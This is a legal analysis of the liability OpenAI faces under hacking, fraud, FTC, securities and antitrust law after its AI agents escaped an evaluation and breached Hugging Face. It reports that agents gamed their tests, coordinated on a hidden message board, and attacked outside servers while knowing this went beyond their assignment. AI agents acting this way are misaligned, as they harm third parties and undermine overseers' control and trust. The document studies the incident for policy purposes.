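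The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

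Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway.

METR had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the very long transcripts, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, although METR said nothing else important to its conclusions was removed. A bigger limitation for a prosecutor is that METR studied what the agents did and why, while a criminal case would depend on what OpenAI's employees knew. Most of the public evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

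### Testing the facts against the hacking law

The main federal law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which provides for both civil and criminal penalties (Congressional Research Service, *Cybercrime and the Law*, 2023). Four of its offenses could be relevant, and they differ in the state of mind they require.

| Offense in 18 U.S.C. 1030 | State of mind about the access | What else prosecutors must prove | Usual maximum prison term for a first offense |
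|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional | The defendant obtained information | 1 year, or 5 in more serious cases |
| (a)(5)(A) | No access required | The defendant knowingly sent code or commands and intentionally caused damage | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional | The defendant recklessly caused damage | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional | The access caused damage and loss | 1 year |

The unauthorized access element is straightforward. Hugging Face lets the public use its website, but it never let OpenAI's agents into its production servers. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya concluded that the act would ordinarily prohibit a person from doing what the agents did.

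The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That easily counts as obtaining information. Damage is a little less certain, because the act defines it as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, and copying a file impairs neither. But running unauthorized code with full control of a server probably counts as damage. Reckless damage is a felony if the victim lost at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating and repairing the intrusion counts toward that.

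Prosecutors would have a respectable argument that OpenAI was reckless. The company knew that its models were good at hacking, deliberately reduced their safeguards, and left the test environment with a limited connection to the outside world. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, called this a plausible theory of liability under the reckless-damage provision.

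Prosecutors would have serious trouble proving intent. Under (a)(5)(B), recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access still has to be intentional. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to get into Hugging Face. When Congress wrote the intent requirement in 1986, the Senate committee said it wanted to punish deliberate intrusions, not mistaken, inadvertent or careless ones. An evaluation that got out of control looks more like carelessness.

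Cohen and colleagues rely on two precedents to get around this. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student had released a program that spread between computers and crashed many of them, though he hadn't meant it to crash them. An appeals court upheld his conviction because prosecutors only had to prove that he intended to access the computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a car owner sued over a Porsche software update that allegedly made cars' systems malfunction. The judge found that the owner had adequately alleged intent.

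Both cases show that a defendant can be responsible for unexpected damage, but neither quite fits because the break-in at Hugging Face was itself unexpected. Morris designed his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, and Porsche meant to send its update to those cars. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack a practice target that OpenAI had set up. The access they intended was lawful, so there was no unlawful intent that a court could carry over to Hugging Face.

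Prosecutors could also use 18 U.S.C. 2(b), which treats someone who willfully causes another to commit a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves. It was designed for people who use an innocent go-between, and an AI agent could perhaps fill that role. But prosecutors would still have to prove that the company acted willfully.

### Is there enough to charge OpenAI?

OpenAI initially maintained that it had neither known about nor foreseen the agents' behavior, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). On August 26 the company published a fuller account, which strengthens the case against it.

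In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents getting online without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The employees on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, the security team closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the affected system. The evaluations then resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

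These facts make it much harder to call the escape unforeseeable. In IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a critic says the security team "very clearly knew" that agents were exploiting the company's software but did not add enough monitoring.

The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* adds that a paper published in May, with co-authors from OpenAI and other companies, had already described agents departing from the assigned method in the same test. One model completed 210 tasks, but 90 of them didn't count because it had exploited a different flaw from the one assigned. The post exaggerates when it treats this as a prediction of the attack. Exploiting the wrong flaw in a test is very different from breaking into someone else's servers, although it did hint at that possibility.

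The legal news site Above the Law made a good case that the evaluation lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness, comparing it to a crash test. Removing safeguards is the industry's normal way to learn what a model can do, and OpenAI had tried to contain the agents. Its response to the July outage was inadequate, but it did not simply ignore the risk. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage did not know that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. The crash-test comparison is weaker after June 27, though, because by then employees knew the agents had been getting past their containment.

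The employees who saw the May activity and those who restarted the evaluation may have been different people. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add up what several employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Prosecutors could make the same argument against OpenAI. But other courts have been skeptical of it, and adding up employees' knowledge doesn't create an intention that none of them had.

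A conviction for hacking looks unlikely on the public evidence, but an investigation would still be reasonable because internal messages might show that people knew more. OpenAI published a long technical account and gave outsiders more than a thousand transcripts, and companies might share much less if such material led to an indictment. That risk is a reason for prosecutors to be lenient towards companies that disclose what happened when deciding on charges, but not a good reason to avoid investigating them.

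### What if employees had known and let the agents continue?

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had noticed on July 11 that the agents were inside Hugging Face and had left them running to see how far they would get. Prosecutors could argue that the access was intentional from that moment. Criminal law seldom punishes people for merely failing to act, but OpenAI was supplying the computing power, and an employee who could switch it off would have been choosing to continue. If the engineer had done this as part of his job and to learn something useful for OpenAI, the company would be guilty too.

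OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the engineer tolerated the intrusion without intending it. A jury might well reject this, especially if the engineer had encouraged the agents or if Hugging Face had asked OpenAI to stop. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil case about an AI browser that shopped on Amazon for its users, the judge gave considerable weight to the claim that Perplexity had continued after Amazon revoked permission. She sided with Amazon at an early stage, but Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) reported that her order was on hold during an appeal.

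The law firm Alston & Bird distinguishes between cases in which a user orders an agent to hack, gives it a vague goal that predictably leads to hacking, or is surprised by what it does. The first is an ordinary crime committed with a new tool. In the third, intent is difficult to prove, though the firm notes that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. The firm published this on July 30, almost four weeks before OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings.

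A company also can't protect itself by refusing to look. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, which the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a court can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Poor monitoring alone wouldn't meet this demanding test, but switching off alerts because the company expected to see a break-in might.

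Employees knew that agents had escaped their restrictions, but no public evidence shows that anyone knew during the attack that the agents were attacking Hugging Face. The next company whose agents attack someone will find it harder to claim surprise, because every large developer now knows about this attack and the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

### What the Justice Department has done so far

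The Justice Department has announced no charges against OpenAI and apparently no investigation of the attack, though one could be under way because grand jury investigations are secret. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the matter told Reuters that someone had notified the FBI before OpenAI noticed the attack.

The publicly known investigations come from state officials and a senator, not federal prosecutors. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and said that continuing to test after detecting the behavior was reckless (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The Delaware Department of Justice, a state agency that Blanche doesn't control,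 also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California filed a civil suit against OpenAI in November.

Trump had already directed the attorney general to prioritize three criminal statutes, which cover identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, along with any other applicable criminal laws. The directive is in Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, his June order on frontier models, and targets "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", according to the White House's text.

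This instruction seems to be aimed at users. Section 4, headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors", doesn't mention developers, unlike the section before it. It also doesn't mention a duty to build safe models. But the word "anyone" doesn't exclude developers, and a company that runs its own agents in an evaluation is using AI as much as any customer is. The order also covers "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone later uses for an unlawful purpose. A prosecutor could cite the order to support charging OpenAI, but could also reasonably decline to do so on the grounds that the order was about hackers.

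Either way, prosecutors would have to prove the same crime as before. Only Congress can create a new crime, so Cohen and colleagues overstated what the order can do when they warned that companies may now face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. On September 29, Attorney General Blanche rejected new AI laws and favored cautious enforcement of the existing ones, according to *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026).

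### When a customer commits the crime

If a paying customer had ordered OpenAI's model to break into Hugging Face, the customer would be guilty of hacking. OpenAI would be guilty of aiding and abetting only if it had helped and had intended the crime to succeed. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court said that a helper must know about the crime early enough to back out.

A company does not aid a crime just by knowing that some of its customers are criminals. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely because the group used their services like everyone else. Two years later, it unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided trafficking by supplying dealers while knowing that some of the guns would reach cartels. Both were civil suits, but the Court drew the principles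 from criminal law. An AI company that sells the same model to millions of people is in a similar position.

A supplier can lose that protection by knowingly encouraging a particular buyer's crime. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a drug company's conviction for conspiring with a small-town doctor. The company had encouraged him to keep ordering morphine in quantities that no honest practice could use. If OpenAI's staff knew that an account belonged to a ransomware gang and gave it a volume discount, prosecutors could make much the same argument.

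The law on material support for terrorism is easier to use, because it requires less intent. 18 U.S.C. 2339B makes it a crime to knowingly provide services or expert advice to a foreign organization that the government has designated as terrorist. Prosecutors need to prove the company knew that the group was designated or that it engages in terrorism, but not that the company wanted to help with an attack. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that the law can cover training such a group in peaceful dispute resolution. An AI company that knowingly kept a Hezbollah account open could therefore be guilty even if the group only used it to translate press releases. But terrorists rarely sign up under their real names, and the provision doesn't cover a lone attacker with no connection to a designated group.

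The weapons laws carry the heaviest penalties. Under 18 U.S.C. 175, anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organization to do so, can go to prison for life. A separate law on chemical weapons covers helping any person, including an individual. 18 U.S.C. 2332a makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction, or to attempt or conspire to use one.

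The federal criminal law that best fits a chatbot is probably 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which prohibits teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, or giving them information about making one, while knowing that they intend to use it for a violent federal crime. Suppose a user tells a model he wants to release a pathogen in the subway, and the model helps him grow it. If no employee sees the conversation, the company probably lacks the knowledge the law requires. If a reviewer reads it and leaves the account open, and the model then gives the user more help, prosecutors would have a real case. The outcome is less clear if an automated monitor flags the conversation but nobody reads the alert.

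This gives companies an incentive not to review conversations, because reviewing them gives a company knowledge that a less careful one lacks. The doctrine of willful blindness weakens that incentive, but only when the company already strongly suspects a particular crime. The developer of an open-weight model, which people can run on their own computers, may never see the conversations.

These laws also don't make it a crime to release a dangerous model. If a developer publishes a model after its own tests show that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, that may be extremely reckless. But the weapons laws require knowledge or intent, and the developer has no particular attacker in mind. Many states have a general crime of reckless endangerment, but federal law has no nationwide equivalent. The federal manslaughter statute applies mainly in places such as federal land and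 ships at sea.

### Lying about safety

Fraud is probably the most practical basis for charging an AI company over safety, because the crime lies in what people said, and prosecutors don't have to explain what an AI agent intended. The wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. 1343, sets a prison sentence of up to 20 years for schemes to get money or property through important lies sent electronically. Suppose OpenAI had tried to win a contract by telling a business customer that its agents had never escaped a test, knowing this was false. That could be wire fraud even if the product worked perfectly, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a victim need not lose money overall.

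Prosecutors have already used fraud law against AI companies, but over claims about what their products could do rather than how safe they were. In 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. Safety claims are harder to use because companies often keep them vague. "We take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove. Prosecutors would have more to work with if a company made a factual claim, such as "an outside laboratory tested this model and found no serious problems."

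Fraud law mainly protects people's money, so physical danger can get less attention in a fraud case. A jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors, and she went to prison. The jury acquitted her of defrauding patients, who relied on the tests for their health.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, knowingly and willfully making an important false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. This applies even if no money is involved and the statement was voluntary and not under oath. The law gives Trump's voluntary arrangements some force, because a developer that is free to withhold its model from the National Security Agency could still be prosecuted for handing over faked test results. Saying nothing is less risky, because concealing something is usually a crime under this statute only if another law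 requires the company to disclose it, and few federal laws require AI developers to disclose anything about safety.

Covering up an incident can be a crime even if the incident itself wasn't. Hackers stole data from Uber in 2016 while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's security. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, paid them to keep quiet and hid the theft from the commission. A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack and says it did so one day after discovering the link, which would make a similar charge difficult.

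Prosecutors can charge a company with a crime for misleading a regulator about safety, as they did with Boeing. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about the plane's flight-control software. Boeing admitted this in 2021 and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and the victims' families. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. The charge against Boeing was possible because the agency had to evaluate the plane and its pilot training before airlines could fly it. AI companies face no such required evaluation, so they could mislead an agency in this way only if they had volunteered for one.

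Deals like Boeing's can also include conditions, such as better compliance programs or an outside monitor. A criminal case could therefore force an AI company to accept the kind of outside auditor that is only voluntary under the September accord. A company the size of OpenAI could easily pay the standard fines unless the losses were huge, because the maximum for a company's felony is generally $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater.

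### Food and drug executives have less protection

Congress can create crimes that require no guilty mind. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, for example, shipping adulterated food is a misdemeanor even if nobody at the company knew it was adulterated. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) that the law also applies to individual managers who share responsibility for the violation.

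In the best-known case, the Supreme Court in 1975 upheld the conviction of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a national grocery chain with 36,000 employees. Food and Drug Administration inspectors had found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse and written to Park, but rodents were still there when they returned. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined $250, but later defendants have gone to jail. Two executives of an Iowa egg company received three-month sentences after a 2010 salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors did not claim that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

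Under such a law, prosecutors in the Hugging Face case would need to show that the agents got out and that a particular executive had the authority to improve the containment or stop the evaluation. They wouldn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to break in, or work out which team knew about the message board. The June 27 alert would play much the same role as the inspectors' letter to Park.

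Many people find it unfair to convict someone who didn't knowingly do anything wrong, and executives facing that risk might cancel useful safety tests or keep quiet about failures. Supporters would reply that top executives are best placed to prevent a disaster, and that the penalty for a first offense is at most a year in jail. But prosecutors can't apply the rule to AI. Courts normally assume that Congress wanted proof of a guilty mind, and the hacking law expressly requires intent. The rule in Park's case also depended on existing standards for keeping food clean. No general federal standard tells a company how securely it must contain its AI agents, so an executive would have no violation to answer for.

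## What can the consumer, securities and competition agencies do?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against a company without proving that anyone there meant to do wrong, so it would avoid the biggest obstacle prosecutors would face over the Hugging Face attack. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, can act against companies that mislead investors. The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce competition law. If Trump had particular agencies in mind when he wrote of "REGULATORY power", these are good candidates. But Congress empowered them to protect consumers, investors and competition, so they can deal with a dangerous AI model only when it also threatens one of those interests.

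### What counts as deceptive or unfair

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim at the time it makes the claim. A developer that advertises that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, without having measured this, breaks the law even if the figure turns out to be right.

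The test for unfairness has been in the statute since 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

That test can cover rare but terrible accidents. In 1984 the FTC decided a case about International Harvester tractors, whose hot fuel could spray out and catch fire when a driver loosened the cap. This happened with very few of the tractors, but some drivers suffered severe burns and at least one died. The Commission found that the company had acted unfairly by not properly warning farmers, because the injuries were serious and a warning would have cost little.

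A frontier model that could help someone make a pathogen looks similar, since the chance of disaster is small but the harm would be enormous. However, the tractor accidents had already happened, so the FTC could cite them. With a pathogen, it would have to convince a judge that a disaster was "likely" before one had happened, and weigh that risk against the benefits millions of people get from the model. It would also have to treat the victims as consumers, though most might never have used the model. But in 2009 a federal appeals court let the FTC protect people who were not a company's customers, in a case about a website that sold their phone records.

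The unfairness test fits the attack on Hugging Face better than the hacking law does. The company had to investigate a break-in that it could hardly have avoided and repair the damage, and poor containment of AI agents benefits nobody. The FTC often treats small businesses as consumers, though it might have to stretch that idea to cover Hugging Face. The agency would not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, so this is probably the federal government's best civil case over the incident.

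### Why a first offense is usually cheap

The FTC has strong powers to demand information. When it suspects a violation, it can send a company a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena for documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a judge to enforce the demand. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to report on how they do business, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. Trump's voluntary framework for frontier models gives officials no such power.

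When the FTC finds a violation, it can order the company to stop. Most companies settle and accept an order that typically lasts 20 years and may require regular outside assessments. The FTC has also made companies withdraw AI systems, though not because of catastrophic risk. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage app, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves.

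But the FTC usually can't fine a first offender. Section 5 is so vague that Congress thought it fair to warn companies before penalizing them. The FTC can seek fines, currently more than $50,000 per violation, if a company breaks an order it is already under or knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule. It can also seek them if the company knew the FTC had already condemned the same practice in a case against someone else. Facebook paid nothing when it accepted a privacy order in 2012, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

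Google, Meta and X, the social network in the same group as xAI, have already accepted long-running FTC privacy orders, so the FTC could seek a fine at once if one of them misled users about their data. But those orders do not cover claims about whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

For decades the FTC could also make first offenders give money back by suing them in federal court under Section 13(b) of its act. That section mentions only injunctions, but the FTC persuaded judges to add refunds. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC can still get refunds under another section, but in a typical Section 5 case it must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or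 fraudulent, which can take years.

### Robot lawyers, fake reviews and companion chatbots

The FTC's AI cases in 2025 were mostly about ordinary false advertising. DoNotPay, which had promoted "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, but the FTC said the tool was only 53% accurate when tested on general content. In August 2025 the agency sued Air AI over claims about how much business customers could earn with its automated phone agents.

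In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, which imitate friends or romantic partners. It used Section 6(b) to order seven companies to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from users' attention. The seven included Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI. This was a serious safety inquiry that covered several frontier developers, but it was about how chatbot conversations affect children.

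The Rytr case is a better guide to how the FTC might treat dangerous models. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. In 2024 the FTC, then under Democratic control, accused the company of giving people the means to post fake reviews, and Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the feature. Andrew Ferguson, at the time a Republican commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC reopened the order and set it aside. It cited Trump's AI plan, which called for a review of old orders that burden innovation, and concluded that the original complaint did not show a violation.

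Ferguson had a reasonable point, because people can also use a review generator to draft honest reviews, and the FTC had not identified any fake review posted with Rytr's help. But the decision makes it harder for this Commission to argue that a developer acts unfairly by selling a general-purpose model that criminals could misuse. A pathogen could do far more harm than a fake restaurant review, which might justify a different answer, but a company's lawyers would still cite the Rytr decision.

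### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's current investigation comes closest to the risks Amodei raised. On September 30, 2026, the day after the White House accord, the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) connected it with growing scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed.

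On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. They cover documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency also plans to make top executives testify, and it will later send demands to outside AI organizations. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites a CBS report that the FTC intends to send one to METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face attack.

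The mix of documents suggests that the FTC is considering both deception and unfairness. Marketing materials would help it show deception if a company's safety claims did not match what its engineers knew. Records of incidents and safeguards could support an unfairness case. The agency has not called any particular conduct illegal and may never bring a case. Even so, sworn testimony from executives would give officials information that the voluntary arrangements don't guarantee.

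Bot Mutiny also correctly repeats a point from ABC News that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties. But unless the companies broke a specific rule or ignored an earlier warning, a successful case would most likely end in an order rather than a large fine. A good order could still matter a great deal. It could require OpenAI to maintain a containment program and let an outside assessor check it for 20 years, making binding what is voluntary under the September accord. The order would have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required "reasonable" data security without defining the term.

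### A developer that skips its safety test

Suppose a developer promises on its website that an outside laboratory will test every new model, before anyone can use it, for its ability to help make biological weapons. After a competitor announces a launch, the developer rushes to release its next model and skips the test.

The promise is a clear factual claim, and it is false. The FTC normally presumes that an express claim is material, but the developer could try to rebut this by arguing that people who pay $20 a month for help with their email don't choose a model for its biological weapons testing. The FTC would have a stronger case if the developer had made the promise in a sales pitch to hospitals or banks. The FTC would not need to show that the model was dangerous, because customers did not get the tested product they were promised.

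The FTC would probably win an order forbidding the developer to misrepresent its safety testing, but it would be unlikely to collect a fine. Refunds would also be hard to get, because customers received a working model and the FTC would have to show how much less it was worth to them without the test.

Now suppose the developer breaks the order by selling three more models for 100 days each before testing them. If a court counted each model's days separately, there would be 300 violations, and the maximum fine would be about $15 million. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, but a court might instead count each misled customer as a violation, which would make the maximum fine far larger.

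As with the accord, the developer could also avoid the problem by openly dropping the promise, and the FTC would then have to rely on its unfairness authority. Because consumer protection law holds companies to their safety promises, it gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise them to promise less.

### What companies have to tell investors

Securities law also emphasizes honesty, but it gives companies less freedom to stay silent. Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement with the SEC describing the main risks of investing in it. After it lists, it must update its disclosures in annual and quarterly reports.

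Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been public companies for years. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told employees in December 2025 that it was preparing for a possible offering in 2026. A company can send the SEC a draft filing confidentially and does not have to publish it until 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. So outsiders may not see how a developer describes its most serious risks until shortly before the sale.

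A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that companies should weigh an event's probability against its likely size. A company therefore can't leave out a possible catastrophe just because it is unlikely. If a company worth $500 billion thinks there is a 1% chance each year that one of its models will cause a disaster that bankrupts it, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, which an investor would certainly want to know about.

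But this calculation includes only what shareholders could lose. If a disaster killed 10,000 people and cost the company $1 billion in settlements, it would include only the $1 billion. The method also doesn't work for human extinction, because shareholders couldn't avoid that loss by investing elsewhere. Amodei and his colleagues have talked about such dangers in public, though, and a prospectus that played them down would expose the company to questions from the SEC and lawsuits from shareholders.

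A public company may also mislead investors by describing a problem as possible after it has happened. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed users' private data, but the next quarterly reports from its parent company, Alphabet, mentioned no new risks. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over the omission. The same court covers San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. If either company goes public and warns that its agents "could" escape a test when it knows they already have, the warning could be misleading.

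Saying nothing is usually safer for a company than saying something misleading. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that leaving something out is not fraud under the SEC's main antifraud rule unless it makes another statement misleading. A separate SEC rule requires public companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But that rule covers harm to the company's own systems and information, so it might not apply if a public company's agents broke into somebody else's servers, as OpenAI's did.

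The SEC has also pursued false claims about using AI, which lawyers call "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. As in the FTC's cases, the AI products did less than the companies said, whereas a frontier developer's investors might worry about a product that does more. The SEC has an advantage over the FTC because it can seek fines for a first offense. Since 2024, however, it has had to take contested fraud cases to a jury to get a fine. It may also be less willing to bring cases about security. In November 2025 it dropped its lawsuit against SolarWinds, a software company it had accused of overstating its defenses before Russian hackers got in.

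### Can disclosure make a company change course?

The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that disclosure can be a strong check. The SEC can stop an initial public offering if the company hides material risks. If the company discloses them, she expects investors to stay away and the product not to be built.

She is right about the SEC's power, but her prediction about investors seems too optimistic. Tobacco companies disclose that their products kill people, and investors still buy the shares. Investors have also put huge sums into Anthropic and OpenAI while employees of both companies publicly warned about extinction. Investors may expect to sell before anything goes wrong. The law also caps their losses at what they invested, so they have no financial reason to care about most of the damage from a disaster that would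 cost society $1 trillion.

The SEC does not judge whether a business is good for the world. If a developer honestly wrote that its next model might kill millions of people, the SEC could ask for clearer wording but could not refuse the offering because of the danger. A company that discloses all its risks does not have to reduce them. Disclosure can still help, because executives have to find out about a risk before they can describe it, and once they sign a document that describes it, they can't easily claim ignorance later.

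### Trump's control over the agencies

Until recently, Trump could not easily have claimed the FTC's powers as his own. Its commissioners had fixed terms, and a 1914 law let presidents fire them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the administration told Slaughter only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities.

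The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it. The Court considered the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies to be executive. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

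The decision directly concerns only the FTC, but dozens of other agencies have similar removal protections that are now in doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in a separate case the same day. The SEC has no such exception. Its statute never mentioned protection from removal, and courts had assumed it. In *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*, Democracy Docket expects Trump to tighten his control over the agencies that regulate the stock market and banking.

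In one respect, the ruling helps Trump's September 14 claim that "we" have power over AI companies, because "we" could fairly include the FTC. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes the agency as now being as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. The ruling lets Trump choose who uses the FTC's powers and for what purpose, but it doesn't add to them. The FTC still can't fine most first offenders or require a safety test before a release.

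Presidential control could make enforcement more energetic, since an agency head who ignores the president's concerns about AI can lose the job. It could also make enforcement depend on whether the president likes the company. Ferguson now chairs the agency investigating OpenAI and Anthropic and helps lead the White House task force asking them to keep their promises under the accord. That gives the task force leverage, because a company under investigation will be reluctant to disappoint someone who can decide whether to sue it. There is no evidence that Ferguson has used the investigation this way, but an independent commission would have given companies more assurance that he couldn't.

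Congress could respond by taking powers back. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. He also noted that a president would probably veto any bill to reclaim those powers.

### The request to slow down together

Amodei's September essay acknowledged that his proposal might break competition law. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get worse products than they would under competition. So Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting.

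The administration was hostile to the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. On September 15 Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption while also lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that he was giving a personal opinion and that Trump would set the government's AI policy. The administration also called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. On this view, the leading companies wanted to stop racing each other and have the government hold everybody else back.

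Some critics on the left agreed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because industries have often presented agreements that suited them as safety measures. But a slowdown by the leaders alone would give smaller rivals and Chinese companies time to catch up. It would protect the leaders only if the government also imposed rules that their rivals found harder to meet. The objection therefore applies better to a pause combined with new regulations, which is what Ferguson criticized, than to a pause alone.

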